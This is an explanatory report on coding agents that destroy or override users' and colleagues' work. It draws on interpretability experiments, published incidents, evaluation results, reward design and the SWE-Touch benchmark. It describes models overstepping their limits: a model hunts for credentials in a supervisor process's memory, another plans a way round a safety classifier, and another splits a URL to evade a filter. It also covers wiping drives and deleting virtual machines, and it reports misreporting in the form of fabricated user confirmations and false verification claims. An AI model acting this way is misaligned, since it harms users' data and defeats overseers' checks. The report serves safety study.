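Transcripts alone rarely show whether an agent was unaware of something or disregarded it, because an agent can know something without writing it down. Anthropic's researchers therefore examined the internal activations of early versions of Mythos Preview during destructive or overeager actions, both in training episodes and in sessions where Anthropic staff used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The incident with the evaluations is not among the episodes they describe in detail, so the results are evidence about that type of incident in general.

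The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many *features*, each of which tends to become active on a recognisable topic, such as risky code. They also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe a single activation in words. To test whether the model uses what these tools pick up, they *steered* it by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it ran.

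In one session, a user asked for a bug fix and a signed commit, but the model lacked the signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that it had done it before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process that supervised it. A feature related to security risks and data leaks became active at the first step and grew stronger during the memory scan. Anthropic concludes that the model represented the actions as possibly unsafe or out of bounds, but finds no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

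In another, even more ambiguous session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right and immediately planned a way around it, while features for policy violation and secrecy were active. In the verbalizer's descriptions, however, the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the two results together to mean that the model tracked that it was circumventing a check but did not represent this as wrong.

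The steering experiments are the most informative part, because they concern destructive actions proper: force-pushing over another developer's branch, deleting files the user hadn't asked to delete, changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action, let the model continue, and compared the results under different steering. Three groups of directions had reliable effects:

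| Direction added to the activations | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive emotion (peaceful, relaxed) | less | more |
| Negative emotion (frustration, paranoia) | more | fewer |
| Careful character (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | more | fewer |

The labels come from the texts the researchers used to find each direction, and don't establish that the model feels relaxed when it deletes a branch. The same pattern appeared without steering. On average, positive directions were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts, and the other two groups of directions were less active.

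The experiments suggest a third explanation, between ignorance and disregard. At least in many cases, the model could apparently have recognised the risk to a colleague's branch but acted before weighing it against the task. It was less likely to do the damage when it deliberated. If this is right, a list of other people's jobs would help only if something also made the agent stop and read it.

An active "danger" feature is also not a reliable sign of deliberate wrongdoing. In the session with the missing credentials, when the researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less, and it often refused to continue and flagged the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model then kept to ordinary methods and never took up the idea. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a large one suppressed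 it. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it, where the idea may prevail at low strength and the judgement at high strength.

The features Anthropic describes concern risk, rule-breaking and concealment, not ownership. A model could represent a deletion as risky without representing that the files belong to a colleague, and the experiments don't test whether changing the model's representation of the owner would change its behavior.

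Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with different safeguards, reports white-box evidence that the model was aware of transgressing in some cases of reckless or destructive behaviour. The researchers ran probes over every transcript during most of the later stages of training, then had an AI investigator examine the suspicious ones, mainly with a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one example, the model was under a rule against direct internet access. It wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments so that a filter wouldn't recognise it. The descriptions of its activations at that point mentioned a deliberate hack to get past the filter.

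That is fairly strong evidence of disregard for a rule, but no other user lost anything, and the detailed examples for Mythos 5 aren't destructive acts. Anthropic also warns that the tool can hallucinate. A description by itself shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The earlier verbalizer has a similar weakness, so the researchers trusted it more when it repeated a concept across many positions in the text.

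Some of the clearest cases of disregard can be identified without interpretability methods. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a subagent (an agent working for another agent) had edited a running job. Both the subagent and its supervisor had written that the human had told them not to edit that job, but the subagent cited the supervisor's instruction as approval. In another case, the model fabricated a message in which the user confirmed an update to an experiment, then made the update. This looks more like ignorance, though an odd kind, since the model itself had produced the false belief about what the user wanted. Anthropic also found agents killing each other's processes in a workspace they were accidentally sharing. All of these were rare, and fabrications and cases where agents stretched their permissions each made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

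### Why a confession is weak evidence

After a deletion, people tend to ask the agent why it did it, and the answer often reads like a confession. Tom's Hardware's *Google's agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* reproduces one from Google's Antigravity, which had emptied a user's D: drive while clearing a cache. The agent apologised at length and explained that the command had hit the root of the drive instead of one folder. It began the explanation with "Based on the logs I reviewed, it appears", so it was inferring the cause from a record, as an outsider would.

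A language model produces such an explanation from the text in front of it, which by then includes the log, the news that the drive is empty and the user's upset messages. A question such as "Why did you ignore my instructions?" already contains most of the answer. The model can write a fluent account of carelessness even if nothing like carelessness produced the command, because the account need not draw on the computation that chose the command. To test how much the account adds, one could give the same log to a different model and prompt it to explain the deletion in the first person. If the second model produces the same account, the first account contains nothing that wasn't already in the log.

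A model's account of its actions can be misleading even when written at the time. Mythos 5 described its attempt to get past the filter as a connectivity test. An account written after the damage, in reply to an accusation, deserves even less trust.

This matters for the PocketOS case, where the interpretation depends heavily on the word "guess". If the agent wrote before the deletion that it assumed the volume was in staging, that would be good evidence that it guessed. If it used the word only when explaining the deletion afterwards, a guess would be one of several plausible explanations, and the agent might never have considered the difference between staging and production.

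Confessions are still useful for the facts in them that somebody can check, unlike statements such as "I was careless", which nobody can confirm from a log. From GPT-5.6 Sol's admission about machine 6, the user learned where to look for missing work. In another of OpenAI's cases, the model updated a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. When somebody challenged it, the model found that the script simply assigned the known answer, which anyone can confirm by opening the script.

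### How often it happens

All three incidents are known because something went visibly wrong and somebody chose to publish it. They show that such damage can happen and help to identify how, but not how often, since nobody counts the sessions in which an agent stopped the right job. Some damage also goes unreported, for example when an agent deletes a colleague's experiment and the colleague assumes the server crashed.

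The same goes for the complaints in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, which users made after the model's release. One of these users, Shumer, acknowledged that he had used full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on his computer. One model might draw more complaints than another because it is more destructive, because more people use it, or because more of its users have switched off the safeguards. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with early versions, but that doesn't give a rate either without the number of sessions.

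Measuring rates of such behavior requires a test that gives every model the same opportunities. Anthropic built one for Mythos Preview using tasks that are hard to complete without side effects. The model takes over a task partway through, has little time and can't reach a human. Another language model simulates the results of its commands, so no real server is at risk. The test counts disrupting other users or services as a destructive failure, and giving up without looking properly for a safe solution as an ineffective one, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. The final Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time and ineffectively a further 0.5%, the lowest rates among the five models tested. The others were Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview.

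If the 0.3% rate carried over to real work, an organisation would see about three destructive actions in every thousand situations like these. But the test, unlike ordinary work, consists entirely of tempting situations, and a model may behave differently when the server is real.

Anthropic's other method starts from real sessions in which a Claude model did something destructive. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive act and have several models continue from there. In the version for Mythos Preview, each model took a single action, and another model judged it. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, though how much less depended heavily on which model had produced the transcripts. Both acted destructively less than 50% of the time, even though every transcript had originally ended in destruction. One incident is therefore weak evidence of what a model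 would do if it faced the same situation again.

The version for Mythos 5 let each model take up to eight actions and averaged the results over transcripts from several models. The averaging matters because a model does worse on its own transcripts, which the researchers selected because it had misbehaved in them. Opus 4.7 simulated most of the environment and also scored the behaviour from 0 to 10, so the results rank the models by severity and don't give a percentage for each. Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8. The damage Mythos 5 caused tended to be larger, for example in a shared database instead of local code.

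Anthropic adds that destructive behavior is rare in absolute terms, with 1–2% of sessions flagged. If that rate applies to ordinary sessions, "rare" understates the problem. A developer who runs ten sessions a day would have one flagged every five to ten days, although many flagged actions may do little harm.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison by continuing transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions in a simulated environment. A model asked to distinguish simulated from real sessions picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at the second-highest severity level, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It suspects that the increase is partly due to greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings,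 and it has seen stronger effects with prompts that emphasise persistence.

The trend across models is mixed. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 scored worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but that finding is too general to rank the model against the others.

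A lower rate can also coincide with worse accidents. Anthropic compares its more capable models to skilled mountain guides, who are more careful than novices but lead their clients up more dangerous climbs. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models in tests of its inclinations, so Anthropic's staff gave it more access and less supervision. The company admits that it didn't recognise the level of risk when it deployed early versions internally, partly because its automated audits struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the problems occurred.

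None of these comparisons changes only the owner of a resource, so they can't show whether an agent treats a colleague's job differently from the user's own. OpenAI's separate destructive-action test, which puts a user's changes in the agent's workspace, does check whether the agent protects someone else's work.

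## OpenAI's Codex models and the user's uncommitted edits

OpenAI built that test after noticing that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the rollout, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). An agent that does little damage when it works alone may therefore become more dangerous because its user is working too.

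OpenAI gives no rates and doesn't explain the pattern. One possible cause is training. If an agent has always been the only writer in its training workspaces, any line it doesn't recognise there is left over from one of its own attempts, and deleting it does no harm. In the developer's folder, the same agent would mistake her 5 in `config.py` for a leftover too. The agent may instead have removed the edits because they were in the way of the task, which would also fit the observation.

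Many of the dangerous commands look like routine cleanup. OpenAI gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of innocent-sounding requests. An agent may carry them out with a hard reset or with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. It may also use `git clean -xfd`, which deletes every file Git isn't tracking, including those the project has told Git to ignore. Developers often keep local passwords and settings in ignored files, and Git has no copy of them. A forced push, also on OpenAI's list, can remove colleagues' commits from the shared copy of a branch.

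### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI's remedy was to add a simulated user to the training. While the agent works on a coding task, a "user model" makes edits that conflict with what the agent is doing. The agent receives a reward if it gets through the rollout without reverting those edits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same procedure for the next two coding models.

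The company hasn't published how it combines this reward with the reward for the task. The simplest way would be to add them:

$$R = r_{\text{task}} + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no user edit reverted}]$$

The last factor is 1 if all the user's edits are still there and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the size of the bonus. Suppose the login task gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. The agent can put the developer's session length back to 30, which is certain to work and gives a reward of 1. Or it can leave her 5 alone and give the failing test its own 30-minute setting, which works with probability $p$ and gives an average reward of $p + b$. Leaving the 5 gives a higher average reward when $p + b > 1$. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent does better by reverting unless it is more than 90% sure the separate setting will work. With a bonus of 0.5, it only has to be more than 50% sure. A small bonus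 would therefore teach the agent to keep the user's edits mainly when it can already pass the tests without reverting them.

This reward depends on who made the change, unlike the penalties in the gridworlds. The training environment can apply it because it has a perfect record of the edits its own simulated user made. The agent doesn't get that record, so it has to work out from the files and its own history which lines came from someone else, or behave in a way that doesn't require knowing. The reward also gives the agent no reason to restore the starting state, so it avoids the interference seen on the Sushi belt.

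The training procedure has gaps, though. As OpenAI describes it, every simulated edit is one the agent should keep, so the training includes no user who typed something by mistake and would want it removed. An agent could also leave the 5 in place but override the session length in a second file that the program loads later. The developer's edit would survive but her bug would stop appearing, and a check that only looks for reverted text would still give the agent the full bonus.

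### Seven scores, and what changed along the way

To test whether the training worked, OpenAI wrote an evaluation of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Higher scores are better. OpenAI does not publish the number of tasks or the exact scoring rule, but a score of 0.75 most likely means that the model behaved well in three quarters of the runs. The later scores here come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

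| Model | Score | What OpenAI reports as new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | training with the simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | extra instructions in the Codex prompt |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | training to undo its own changes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | |

The rising scores are weak evidence that the training worked. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model trained with the simulated user, scored 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. But GPT-5.1-Codex had scored 0.04 higher than its own predecessor, with no such training on record. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also differed from GPT-5.1-Codex in other ways. OpenAI reports no comparison of the same model trained with and without the simulated user, which would be a proper test.

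The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. For that model, OpenAI also changed the prompt in the command-line version of Codex to have the model ask the user about conflicting edits before proceeding. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges that it evaluated and deployed earlier models with additional prompting to reduce overwrites. An unknown part of these scores is therefore due to the prompting.

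With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train the same caution into the models without the extra prompting, partly so that they could work more independently. It also added a second score for completing a challenging task correctly without overwriting the user's data:

| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
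| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

(GPT-5.5 has 0.88 here and 0.90 in its own card. OpenAI warns that scores for older models shift a little between cards, because it tests recent snapshots.)

If the second column counts the runs that passed on both points, GPT-5.5 got the task right in only half of the runs in which it preserved the user's changes. An agent that reads two files and gives up also preserves those changes. All the earlier scores would also count such a run as a success, so some of the rise from 0.66 to 0.90 could have come from models that attempted less, although nothing in the cards suggests that they did.

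The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the preview version of the card, approved of training the protection into the model but called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". The drop from 0.88 to 0.83 is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 had its cautious prompt in this comparison. If it did and Sol didn't, Sol may be just as careful as GPT-5.5 would be without the prompt. A user who runs Sol without such a prompt would still be worse off.

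OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures destructive actions by agents using email, messaging, project-management and sales applications. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each can be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When OpenAI prompted Sol with a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, its rate also fell to 0.0%, without retraining. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the tasks don't involve coding beside a user.

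### Three rules in the Codex prompt

Under OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5-Codex, the agent should assume that changes it did not make are the user's, and it should not revert them unless the user explicitly asks. If unexpected changes appear while the agent is working, it should stop and ask the user how to proceed.

The last rule is the most useful to a developer working in the same folder. If the 5 was already in `config.py` when the agent started, the agent can usually leave it alone and continue the login fix. If the 5 appears halfway through, the developer may be working on the same code at that moment, and the agent has no good way to guess what she is doing. Asking her avoids the guess but interrupts her.

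When a second agent is working in the same folder, an agent that assumes unfamiliar changes are the user's can cause damage even if it reverts nothing. Suppose the second agent changes the arguments of the login function as an experiment. The first agent takes this for the user's decision and adapts six other files to it. When the second agent abandons the experiment and restores the function, those six files break. The assumption kept the first agent from deleting the experiment, but it also led the agent to treat the experiment as if it had the user's authority. The first agent could have left the function alone without assuming anything about who had changed it.

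Stopping to ask also works poorly when changes are frequent. If the second agent changes the first agent's files every ten minutes, a two-hour task could be interrupted a dozen times, and the user often couldn't explain the change because she didn't make it. She would probably tell the agent to stop asking, and then the rule would no longer protect her own edits.

Even without a second agent, the assumption works only if the agent remembers its own changes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work on one task over millions of tokens through *compaction*, which condenses earlier work so that the model can continue with a fresh context. If the condensed version omits a helper function that the agent wrote three hours earlier, the agent will conclude that the user wrote it when it next comes across the function, and will protect it from then on. This does harm only when the user asks the agent to remove its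 own work, because the agent will leave the function in place.

### "Undo your changes"

Suppose that the developer and the agent have both been working since the last commit, and that neither has committed anything. They made five edits in this order:

1. The developer sets the session length in `config.py` to 5.
2. The agent starts work and rewrites the password check in `login.py`.
3. The developer rewords an error message further down in `login.py`.
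4. The agent adds a limit on login attempts to `config.py`.
5. The developer adds a line to `session.py` that logs every expired session.

She then decides that she doesn't like the fix and types "undo your changes".

A hard reset to the last commit removes both of the agent's edits with one command, but it also removes the developer's three, because Git doesn't record who made uncommitted edits. Git then reports a clean working tree, and the developer is left with the 30, the old error message and no log line.

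More careful versions of the same idea also fail:

| What the agent does | Agent's edits removed | Developer's edits that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restores every file to the last commit | 2 of 2 | none |
| Restores only the files it edited to the last commit | 2 of 2 | the log line |
| Restores a snapshot from the moment it started work | 2 of 2 | the 5 |
| Reverses its own two edits | 2 of 2 | all three |

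The second plan fails because both writers edited `config.py` and `login.py`. The third fails because the developer kept working after the agent had started. This is a practical case of the baseline problem from the gridworlds. She wants the folder to contain her three edits and neither of the agent's. The folder was never in that state, so no snapshot of it exists and the agent has to construct that state itself.

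To do so, it needs a record of each of its own edits, including the file, the exact text before and after, and the order of the edits. It then works backwards through the record. In `config.py` it deletes the line with the login limit, and in `login.py` it replaces the new password check with the old one. It should search for the text rather than a line number, because the developer's edits may have moved the lines. If the text is no longer there, say because she has raised the limit from 3 to 10, the line is now partly hers and the agent should ask her.

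An agent that uses an editing tool often already has a record of most of its changes, since the tool call typically contains the old and new text. But if the agent renames a variable in forty files with a shell command, the transcript contains only the command, and compaction can remove even that. The harness could instead compare the folder before and after each command. However, if the developer saves a file while the command is running, the comparison includes her edit among the agent's changes, and undoing those changes later deletes it.

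An agent can also copy the whole working tree before undoing anything, which takes little effort and needs no record of who made which changes. The forum user who reported losing months of uncommitted work to Codex could have recovered everything from such a copy.

OpenAI began to test this kind of request with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In that card, OpenAI observes that destructive actions can be especially common in tasks that invite deletion, such as reverting files or cleaning up, when users or other agents keep changing the workspace. It therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work. This work was "implicit", which presumably means that nobody pointed it out to the agent. The test uses long and challenging rollouts and gives two scores, shown here beside the earlier one:

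| Model | Destructive-action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

OpenAI doesn't define the two new scores. "User work preserved" seems to be the share of runs in which the user's changes survived, and "perfect reversion" seems to be the share in which the agent also removed all its own changes.

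On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex lost user work in 92% of the runs, even though it scored 0.88 on avoidance. It did better than its predecessor on avoidance but worse on both undo scores. When the task was to revert something, it did not apply whatever it had learned about leaving a user's edits alone.

GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work far more often (0.53 against 0.08), while its avoidance score hardly changed. The new training is the most likely explanation, though again OpenAI changed other things between the two models. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it was much better at finding and removing its own edits. Among the runs in which the user's work survived, the share with a complete undo rose from about a third (0.18 of 0.53) to about nine tenths (0.52 of 0.57). GPT-5.5 still destroyed some of the user's edits in 43% of runs.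 These are deliberately hard cases, so users shouldn't expect that rate in ordinary use, but copying the folder before typing "undo your changes" is still a sensible precaution.

### A model of the user or a habit of not reverting

An agent rewarded for leaving a simulated user's edits in place could learn to keep track of what the user has changed and why, and act accordingly. It could instead learn a habit of not reverting lines it doesn't remember writing, without any notion of a user. The two strategies earn nearly the same reward in the training environment but lead to different behavior elsewhere, so it matters which one the model learned.

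The undo scores of GPT-5.3-Codex are the best published evidence that its restraint with the user's edits is a habit, and a rather narrow one. If the model had known which lines were the user's, it should have been able to keep them when asked to remove its own. A general reluctance to revert would also have preserved the user's work, though it would have left the agent's edits in place. The model neither spared the user's lines nor held back from reverting. It seems to have left edits alone when they turned up during a task, but not when someone asked for an undo. However, the rollouts were long, so the model may instead have known whose lines were whose for the first hour and then lost track.

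OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue its staff's coding sessions in simulation. GPT-5.5 did significantly worse in some categories of misbehaviour, including some that involved acting as though existing work was its own. Nearly all of the increase was low in severity, and the description could cover anything from deleting a user's function to taking credit for it. Still, GPT-5.5 made this attribution error more often than its predecessor, despite scoring higher on both destructive-action tests. In a separate case, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted three virtual machines that its user hadn't named and force-removed worktrees that may have held uncommitted work, even though OpenAI had trained it not to overwrite users' data. One case proves little about a model, but it is the kind of failure to expect if the training taught a rule about editing files rather than a concern for other people's work.

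The case for a user model is that coding agents constantly have to revert failed fixes, and an agent that never did so would finish fewer tasks. Training that rewards both success and restraint therefore favours an agent that can tell its own edits from the user's. The conflicting edits may also reward some understanding of what the user is doing. An agent that knows only that it mustn't touch the 5 may get stuck, but one that has worked out that the 5 is there to help find a bug will see that the login test needs its own setting.

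GPT-5.5's score of 0.52 for perfect reversion is hard to explain unless the model has some ability to tell its own edits from others'. But a model could revert its work perfectly by removing what it wrote and leaving the rest, whether the rest came from a user, a second agent or a formatting tool, without any idea of what any of them wanted. The scores are therefore fair evidence that the later models can often identify their own work, but almost no evidence that they understand the user's work, which none of OpenAI's published tests of conflicting edits requires.

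A test that did would use situations in which the two kinds of agent should act differently:

| Situation | Habit of not reverting | Model of the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer has mentioned that the 5 is only for her bug hunt. The bug is now fixed, and she asks the agent to get the code ready for release. | leaves the 5 | restores the 30, or asks |
| She has pasted half an email into the middle of `login.py`. | works around it | points it out |
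| The agent can pass the tests by overriding the session length in another file. | overrides it | sees that this would hide her bug |

The last situation is the most informative, because the agent can do harm there without reverting anything. The existing reward doesn't obviously discourage that harm, so an agent that avoids it has probably learned more than the rule.

Each situation needs a second version in which only the user's purpose differs. For the first situation, the second version has the developer say that five-minute sessions are the new company policy, so the agent should keep the 5. A model that restores the 30 in the original and keeps the 5 in the second version is using what it knows about the developer, while one that does the same thing in both is following a habit, cautious or reckless. The prompt should leave out the rule against reverting, because otherwise the result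 would partly measure how well the model follows instructions. Some of the edits should come from a second agent, to test whether the model treats every unfamiliar line as if the user had written it.

The planted edits would also have to look real. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra continue coding sessions from inside the company, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognises an edit as planted may protect it only for that reason. Edits replayed from recordings of real developers would be harder to recognise as planted than edits from a program that simulates a developer.

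## SWE-Touch: coding tasks in which the user changes the code

SWE-Touch, a public benchmark from August 2026, uses user edits that obstruct the task, so an agent can usually finish only by changing or removing what the user wrote. In OpenAI's training, by contrast, the agent should keep every edit the simulated user makes.

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) present the SWE-Touch benchmark in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*. To gauge how common shared work is, they analysed SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents, and found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions.

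This probably doesn't mean that the user was editing while the agent worked. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool. At each commit, the tool works out which lines the user wrote and which the agent wrote. In the first release, agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of sessions. Tan and colleagues may have counted the remaining 59%, but that includes the 23% of sessions in which the user wrote all the committed code and the agent perhaps only explained code or ran commands. Both wrote committed code in about a third of sessions (33.9% in the September 2026 version), and a commit doesn't show whether they worked at the same time. Baumann and colleagues also warn that their attributions can be inconsistent when both change the same file simultaneously, the case that matters most here.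 Sessions in which both write code are common, but nobody has counted how often their edits conflict.

In an earlier paper, *SyncMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested whether agents can recover once their picture of a repository is out of date. They call an agent out of sync when its belief about the repository, $B_k$, differs from the actual state, $S_k$. To create such cases, they took functions from 21 projects and rolled each one back through its Git history to a version that made the tests fail. The agent then had 30 turns to repair the mismatch, during which it could explore the code, propose a solution, or ask a simulated colleague who knew the answer.

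The best of seven models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered in 28.18% of cases when working alone and in 33.70% when it could ask. It used 4.86% of its turns to ask, and the other models used fewer. GPT-4o mini, which recovered in about 4% of cases alone, succeeded in 86.33% when it received full instructions at the start. So the models could usually write the repair when told what was needed, but they rarely found that out themselves or asked. These models are from 2024, so their success rates don't show how well current agents would do. The mismatch also existed before each run began, whereas in SWE-Touch the code changes while the agent is working on it.

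### An edit that blocks the task

SWE-Touch adds user edits to tasks from existing benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent must change the project's code so that certain failing tests pass and the passing ones still do. One of these tasks is to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. A Django site can use several databases, but when Django renames a certain kind of record in one of them, it wrongly saves the new name to the default database. The fix is to add one argument to the save command, specifying which database to use.

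To find where a user's edit would matter, the researchers had three models attempt each task alone and looked for lines that all three had changed. If there were none, they could use lines that all three had read. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, then wrote a small edit near those lines. The researchers told it to make a plausible mistake, as a confident developer might, and to avoid obvious sabotage. The edits change 7.0 lines on average, about half the length of the correct repair. For the Django task, the agent added an early exit that stops the renaming unless the record is in the default database. Above it, the agent wrote a comment incorrectly claiming that a later step will handle the other databases.

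Each edit then had to meet three conditions:

$$V(R + e) = 0, \qquad V(R + f) = 1, \qquad V(R + e + f) = 0$$

$R$ is the original code, $e$ the user's edit and $f$ the reference repair, which is known to be correct. $V$ is 1 if the tests that the bug had broken now pass, and 0 otherwise. The other databases get the new name with only the repair, but not with only the early exit. With both, Django reaches the early exit first and never runs the repaired save command.

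The last condition excludes edits that the correct fix would make harmless, so an agent can't succeed by writing the reference repair and leaving the user's lines in place. Of 192 edits, 150 met all three conditions. The researchers also used the other 42, although they couldn't test them in combination with the reference repair because it could not be applied to the edited file. They found no suitable edit for another eight tasks, in which the agent received only messages.

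The edit appears when the agent reads or changes the affected code. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o, sends a message with it asking the agent to keep the change and build on it. This happens up to three times per run. GPT-4o is instructed to play someone who is sincerely mistaken. The user is friendly at first, claims in the second message to have checked this part of the code, and by the third insists that the agent stop reverting the edit.

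SWE-Touch applies the same edit each time. If the agent has removed the edit, this restores it. If the agent has left it in place, the file may end up with several copies, which no real developer would want. If the agent has rewritten the code so much that the edit no longer fits, the agent receives only the message. The edit took effect all three times in 4,426 of 5,399 runs and never took effect in 346.

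### Nine models with and without the edits

Each model attempted the same 200 tasks three times alone and three times with the edits. The figures are percentages of tasks solved. The last column covers only the tasks that a model solved in most of its runs alone, and gives the percentage it still solved in most runs with the edits.

| Model | Alone | With edits | Change (points) | Still solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
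| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 | 95.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 | 78.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 | 81.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 | 83.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 | 60.8 |

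Every model scored lower with the edits, by 7.7 points on average. The size of the loss varied widely, and a model's score when working alone was a poor predictor of it. For example, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max have nearly the same score in the first column but are almost eight points apart in the second.

For the two strongest models, the loss is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.5 lost eight tasks that it had mostly solved alone and gained seven that it had mostly failed. Opus 4.8 lost seven and gained three. Qwen3-Coder lost 47 and gained nine, a difference that chance doesn't explain. The strong models may be better at recognising a wrong edit. Because the projects are public, these models may also remember some of the correct fixes, which wouldn't help in a private repository.

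Tan and colleagues also tested longer tasks, 25 each from the benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, with two runs per condition. The correct repairs run to hundreds of lines. The edits are still small, but each run receives three different ones, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the number of steps the model had needed when working alone. Scores fell by an average of 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost no points on SWE-Bench Pro but lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE, equivalent to five and four of the 50 runs per condition. Several weaker models had solved almost no DeepSWE tasks even without the edits, so their scores could barely fall, which lowers the average loss. These results make it doubtful that the two leading models are unaffected by such edits, but they don't support a ranking.

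### The message, the edit and the helpful edit

An agent might fail because the edit is wrong, because the user is insistent, or because any interruption throws it off. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran four of the models once more with only part of the intervention. The table gives the change in points compared with working alone:

| Model | Message only | Silent edit only | Both |
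| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

Each score comes from a single run of 200 tasks, so one percentage point is two tasks, and only MiniMax M2.7's losses are large enough to take seriously individually. Still, the silent edit lowered the scores of all four models, while the message alone lowered only one model's score. The summary posted with *SWE-Touch* concludes that the edit itself causes the drop.

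A message announcing the edit helped only GLM 5.1, which suggests that agents didn't fail mainly because they missed the edit. But the message also asks the agent to keep the edit, and this request could have the opposite effect from the announcement. The experiment doesn't include a neutral message, such as "I've just changed this function", which would show the effect of the announcement alone.

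To test the third explanation, the researchers used helpful edits, which are small patches from the reference repair that advance the solution without completing it. Across seven models, the average solve rate fell by 0.1 points with these edits, from 75.1% to 75.0%, and by 7.2 points with the conflicting edits. An outside change alone is therefore not enough to disrupt the agent. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the helpful edit arrives only once, after the agent has already changed the code in question.

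The score depends only on the tests, so an agent that deleted the user's helpful lines and wrote equivalent ones itself would pass. The result is evidence that helpful edits don't stop agents from passing, but not that agents preserve those edits.

### Keeping the wrong code

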